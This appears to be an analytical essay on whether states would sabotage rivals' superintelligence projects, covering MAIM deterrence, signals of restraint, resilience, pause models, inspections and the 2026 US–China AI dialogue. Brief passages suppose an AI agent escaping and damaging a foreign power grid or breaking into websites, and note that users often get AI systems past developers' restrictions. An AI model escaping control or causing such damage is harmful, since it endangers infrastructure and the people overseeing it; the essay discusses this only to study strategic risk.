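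Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid. Courts similarly enforce imprecise standards, such as laws that require people to act reasonably. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states begin with ambiguous limits and clarify them through regular talks, and that mild sabotage could serve as a warning.

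These examples show that states can deter without saying how much damage they will tolerate. But a power grid failure is obvious, while an intelligence recursion might look from outside like any other busy data centre. A rival could therefore be unsure whether one was happening, as well as how far to let it go before responding.

Mild sabotage would also make a poor warning if it stayed hidden. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers it an advantage that a developer may mistake an attack for an ordinary technical failure, but a developer that makes this mistake learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

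Other critics focus on what rivals can observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires states to monitor each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

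Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but blame the race itself. They argue that states would be tempted to attack on bad information whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and that inspections would improve the information. This answers part of the criticism, but a government that has promised to attack at a certain point also has to prepare to attack and protect its reputation for keeping its word, which may make a doubtful warning harder to ignore. Rehman and colleagues feared that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

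Inspections would help, but a state might have to use threats to get them. The MAIM paper suggests demanding access under threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections, a state can't credibly threaten to respond to activity it can't see. The state could instead threaten to attack ordinary data centres or other assets unless inspectors were let in, but the other side would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

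### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list features that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear trigger, visible attacks, known attackers and retaliation that is almost certain to succeed. They find that most of these are missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this is the wrong standard because MAIM does not rely on retaliation.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
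|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Attacking with nuclear weapons | Trying to build a dominant AI |
| Main threat | Punishment after the attack | Stopping the project before it succeeds |
| Evidence needed | Incoming missiles or explosions | The project's progress and likely use |
| Result of waiting | The state can still retaliate | The state may lose its chance to act |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's society | Each side's AI projects |

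Hendrycks and Khoja are right that some criticisms of deterrence by sabotage are mistaken. In nuclear deterrence, a state's second-strike capability has to survive an attack, but a state whose AI project had been sabotaged could usually still sabotage its rival's. A developer may also hesitate to start a project that someone will probably sabotage, even if it would never find out who did it.

The remaining differences, however, make MAIM less stable. A nuclear power that receives a doubtful warning can wait, because its surviving weapons could still punish a real attack. Under MAIM, waiting could be fatal because, as Rehman and colleagues point out, a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to prevent the other from attacking at all. The threatening state therefore has to act early, when it has the least information.

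Mazarr concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to make one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI programmes more resilient to attack, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM.

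Hendrycks and Khoja point out to critics that nuclear deterrence has survived even though its assumptions have often not held. They also argue that MAIM would only have to last for some years. But two states with no experience of this kind of deterrence would have to learn its rules during those years, while the technology changed.

### A suspected training run

Suppose a leading state operates a large AI campus, and a trailing state fears that the leading state will attempt an intelligence recursion. The trailing state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one is already under way. An informant then reports that AI systems have taken over all research at the leading state's main laboratory. The leading state denies this.

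The trailing state's two intelligence agencies disagree about how reliable the report is. Both think there was an 80 per cent chance of receiving it if a recursion was under way. One puts the chance of a false report at 20 per cent if there was no recursion, so its estimate that a recursion is under way rises from 20 to 50 per cent: 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16). The other thinks informants exaggerate more often and puts the chance of a false report at 40 per cent, so its estimate rises from 20 to only 33 per cent: 0.16/(0.16 + 0.32).

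If the recursion is real and nobody stops it, the trailing state loses 100. Covert sabotage of the right site works half the time and brings an expected loss of 5 from retaliation. Missiles always work if they hit the right site, but bring an expected loss of 25. The trailing state may know every site, or half the possible locations may be hidden from it. The trailing state's expected losses are as follows.

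| Sites | Chance that the recursion is real | Wait | Covert sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known | 33% | 33 | 22 | 25 |
| All known | 50% | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| Half hidden | 33% | 33 | 30 | 42 |
| Half hidden | 50% | 50 | 43 | 50 |

If the trailing state knows every site, its choice between malware and missiles depends on which of its disagreeing agencies its leaders believe. Missiles would certainly stop a real bid for dominance, so the threat is strong enough to deter one. But if the leaders believe the more alarmed agency and attack, there is an even chance that they are bombing a harmless commercial project.

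If half the possible sites are hidden, the trailing state would choose covert sabotage over missiles on either estimate, and the sabotage would stop only one real project in four. A leading state that valued success at 100 and spent 10 on the attempt would still expect to gain 65, so the threat would not deter it. Hidden sites make a mistaken missile strike less likely but also make the race more attractive.

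Now suppose the leading state lets inspectors into its known campus and they find nothing. The more alarmed agency's estimate falls only from 50 to 33 per cent, because the project could still be at a hidden site. The trailing state would still see a one in three chance of disaster, but sabotaging the known campus would be pointless and it would have no other suitable target, so it might threaten something unrelated to AI.

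An inspection that found no violations would remove the rival's fear only if the leading state had declared every site and the rival believed the list was complete. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's case for combining threats with verification. But the list would also give the rival a full set of targets, and the leading state would have to trust the rival not to attack them after another false report.

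## What could remove the reason to attack?

A state has reason to attack a rival's AI programme if it expects to lose more by waiting than by attacking. The leading state can try to change that expectation by convincing the other state that it would not misuse its new power, or by making an attack less likely to work. The two sides can also agree on limits that keep power from shifting, or let each other see enough of their programmes to correct exaggerated fears.

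### Promising restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. Because a state could promise this without meaning it, the paper looks for costly signals, which it classifies by when the state incurs the cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect other states' sovereignty |
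| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Keeping AI chips in a country that could seize them |

The troops and the base signal a willingness to fight, but a state can't signal restraint by spending money, because an aggressive state would spend it just as readily. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 40 to a state that would use its AI peacefully. It is worth 140 to a state that plans to dominate its rivals, because that state also gets to carry out its plan. The aggressive state would pay any amount the peaceful one would, so rivals can't use the payment to tell which kind of state they face.

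A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is larger than the gain. If domination is worth 100, a state that would lose 30 in reputation will still break its word. Losing chips held abroad could be a larger penalty. The United States could use the chips remotely, and the host country could destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

*Demonstrating Restraint* admits two problems with all such signals. First, a state's promises weaken as its power grows. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a state whose economy AI has transformed, and a state that no longer needs other countries has little reason to fear their disapproval. It might even take its chips back by force. Second, intentions change, and leaders may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

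The paper also considers "foreclosure guarantees", which would make misuse impossible instead of just discouraging it. An example is an active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Developers could similarly train AI systems to refuse to help attack another country, whoever asks. But users often get AI systems to do things that developers tried to prevent. A rival would also have to verify that every known system had this restriction and that no secret system lacked it. Even then, the United States could ask a restricted system for scientific discoveries and turn them into weapons without the system's help.

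More ordinary measures include giving Congress more control over first strikes. The wording of such a law would matter, because a 2014 war powers bill applied to combat operations lasting more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might take much less time. New oversight rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

But a rival may not need complete reassurance. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, a state attacked if it saw more than about a 19 per cent chance of a large loss of power. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use that advantage to dominate China. The combined chance is 25 per cent, so China attacks. If American restraint lowers the second figure to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls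 to 15 per cent and China waits.

Some Americans would object that reassurance concedes too much. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the United States must win the race, because only a healthy lead would give democracies enough room for error and make it realistic to limit the spread of superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* replies that the United States would give up only the ability to threaten other states' survival, in exchange for a lower risk of war. The United States made similar choices in the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

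This is a good answer for promises and rules about how AI systems behave, which leave the American lead intact. It is less convincing for chips held abroad, since the host country might seize them on a false pretext. The paper itself expresses doubt that the United States should give up so much sovereignty.

Karl Mueller, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, warns that racing hard makes rivals harder to reassure, but that holding back may not reassure them much either. He recommends that the leading state at least avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its military. Governments have limited influence over such exaggeration, because AI companies make large claims to attract investment.

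### Making an attack less likely to succeed

Resilience does not require a rival to trust anyone. Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI sector better able to survive an attack and prepare to counter its rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

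Mueller's essay lists ways to protect an AI programme, such as active defences, concealment, hardened buildings and spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. Most of these could not hurt anyone, so they should frighten a rival less than new missiles would. But the owner has to pay for them in advance, companies may resist the loss of efficiency, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

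Protection also does less to deter attacks that carry a small expected loss for the attacker. Suppose stopping a project is worth 50 to a rival. A missile strike with an expected loss of 25 from retaliation is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent, whereas malware with an expected loss of 1 is worthwhile at any chance above 2 per cent.

Hardening could even prompt an earlier attack if the rival sees its opportunity disappearing. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a programme is dangerous, and will find out in two years whether it is. A dangerous programme would do the rival 100 units of harm, while launching an attack would do it 25. An attack now has a 70 per cent chance of success, but hardening would reduce this to 20 per cent within two years.

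| Rival's choice | Expected loss without hardening | Expected loss with hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, and attack later only if worthwhile | 27.5 | 50 |

The rival would leave an unprotected programme alone for two years, and half the time it would learn by waiting that it has no need to attack. With hardening, a later attack would no longer be worthwhile, so the rival attacks now rather than accept an even chance of losing 100.

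The leading state could avoid an attack by hardening its programme before its rival becomes alarmed, or by offering reassurance while it hardens the programme. If reassurance persuaded the rival that there was only a 30 per cent chance that the programme was dangerous, the rival would expect to lose 34 by attacking now and 30 by waiting. A shrinking opportunity to attack does not always lead to war. Britain did not attack the German fleet while the fleet was weak, because Britain expected to stay ahead by building more ships.

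Mazarr combines resilience with reassurance in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, and calls the result Resilient Equilibrium. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch China's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The plan centres on resilience, which includes better cybersecurity and disaster planning across society as well as protection for data centres.

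Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one state gains control. He therefore worries less about a sudden shift in power than about a series of AI accidents and terrorist attacks, which bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent. If he is right, neither state has much reason to attack, whether or not it has promised not to. If one state does leap ahead, the promise matters most, but its rival is also most tempted to break it. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and his case for resilience is stronger because it holds whether or not one state leaps ahead.

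### Agreeing to pause

A moratorium on superintelligence could prevent the power shift itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a pause can be in a state's own interest. This contradicts critics who often call a moratorium unrealistic because each state would do better to keep racing whatever the other did. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

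In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and coming second safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced, a figure the paper bases on surveys of experts, and zero if the winner paused to make its system safe.

A state will stick to a mutual pause if

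C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1.

r is the 15 per cent risk from racing, and P is the state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B, the speed the state gains by racing, equals r/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states.

| Situation | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Mutual race is unstable if C is above |
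|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first situation, both states race if C is below 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

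A clear lead can undermine a pause. If one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, that state prefers to pause but its rival races. The rival can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses.

These thresholds look low if a catastrophe could mean human extinction, but they depend on what leaders believe about the risk. The model assumes that a state gains speed only by giving up safety. An official who thought racing would bring the same speed with only a 1 per cent risk would accept a mutual pause only if C were at least about 38, instead of 1.6.

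The model also gives both states the same C, but governments may disagree about it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at 2024 talks in Switzerland dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. But a government gives up very little by founding an institute, so this is weak evidence that it would stop a programme it considered vital.

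The most serious limitation for preventing an attack is that a pause in this model only makes the race safer, and one state still wins. If the winner takes all, the loser ends up as weak as it would have after a reckless race, so it still has a reason to attack. The model does not include that option. A moratorium would remove this reason only if it lasted, or if the two states agreed on how to share what came after it.

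In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Katzke and Futerman, who also wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing defeats its own purpose. To win, they say, the United States would have to avoid provoking an attack, keep control of an AI built in a hurry, and stop the few people in charge of it from overpowering American democracy. They conclude that both sides should prefer mutual restraint and that each would race only if it thought the other was racing.

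Katzke and Futerman add that the worse a race would be, the less reliable verification needs to be. The model that Roussel and colleagues use supports this. In the first situation in the table, if C is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause too. This threshold falls to 48 per cent if C is 3 and to 13 per cent if C is 6.

This argument will not persuade leaders who are confident that their engineers can control the AI. The danger to democracy gives an authoritarian government no reason to hold back. Even a sincere proposal might fail. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American offer to limit a capability as a trap.

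### Monitoring without revealing targets

Any agreed limit needs monitoring, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy attack. For some weapons, no level of inspection is both thorough enough to verify a deal and limited enough to be safe.

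Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this to AI in another essay for Kreps and colleagues. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because nuclear work takes place at separate sites, so a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces. AI inspectors might need to examine algorithms, training data and how the government uses a model, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

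One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI, for example by requiring different hardware. This might help limit AI weapons, but it would not help a rival find out whether a commercial laboratory was close to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful that a superintelligence project would stand out, but that seems doubtful while companies use the same chips to train models and serve customers.

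Inspectors who only counted a data centre's chips and measured its electricity use would expose few secrets, but they would learn little about the work inside. If they examined the training code, they would learn more but expose more secrets. Resilience can make inspection safer, because a state that could withstand an attack risks less by revealing where its data centres are.

Iraq's behaviour after the 1991 Gulf War fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. Saddam Hussein's government secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons that year, but it kept obstructing the UN inspectors who could have confirmed this because it feared they would help its enemies attack the regime. American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, and when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included those services. Saddam also obstructed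 the inspectors because he wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons.

The evidence from Iran is more mixed. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, but the attackers already knew where the main plants were and probably did not need inspectors to find them.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have made some progress on communication. The talks in Switzerland achieved little, partly because China wanted to discuss American export controls instead. But in November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when the powerful hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments.

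After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

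Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest the channel might cover an AI agent that breaks into foreign websites, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share with each other.

As of 11 November, the United States and China were still setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

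A working communication channel between Washington and Beijing could keep an accident from starting a war. If an American AI agent escaped and damaged the Chinese power grid, Washington could warn Beijing before Beijing mistook the accident for sabotage. But Beijing might not believe the warning, since a saboteur could give the same explanation. Accident reports also wouldn't show either government how close the other was to superintelligence, so they would do little to reduce the fear behind a preventive attack. Talks about testing might reduce that fear more, if officials shared results as well as methods.

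Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He told a panel that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. That belief also gives China less reason to attack, because a state that expects to catch up has less to fear from a rival's temporary lead.
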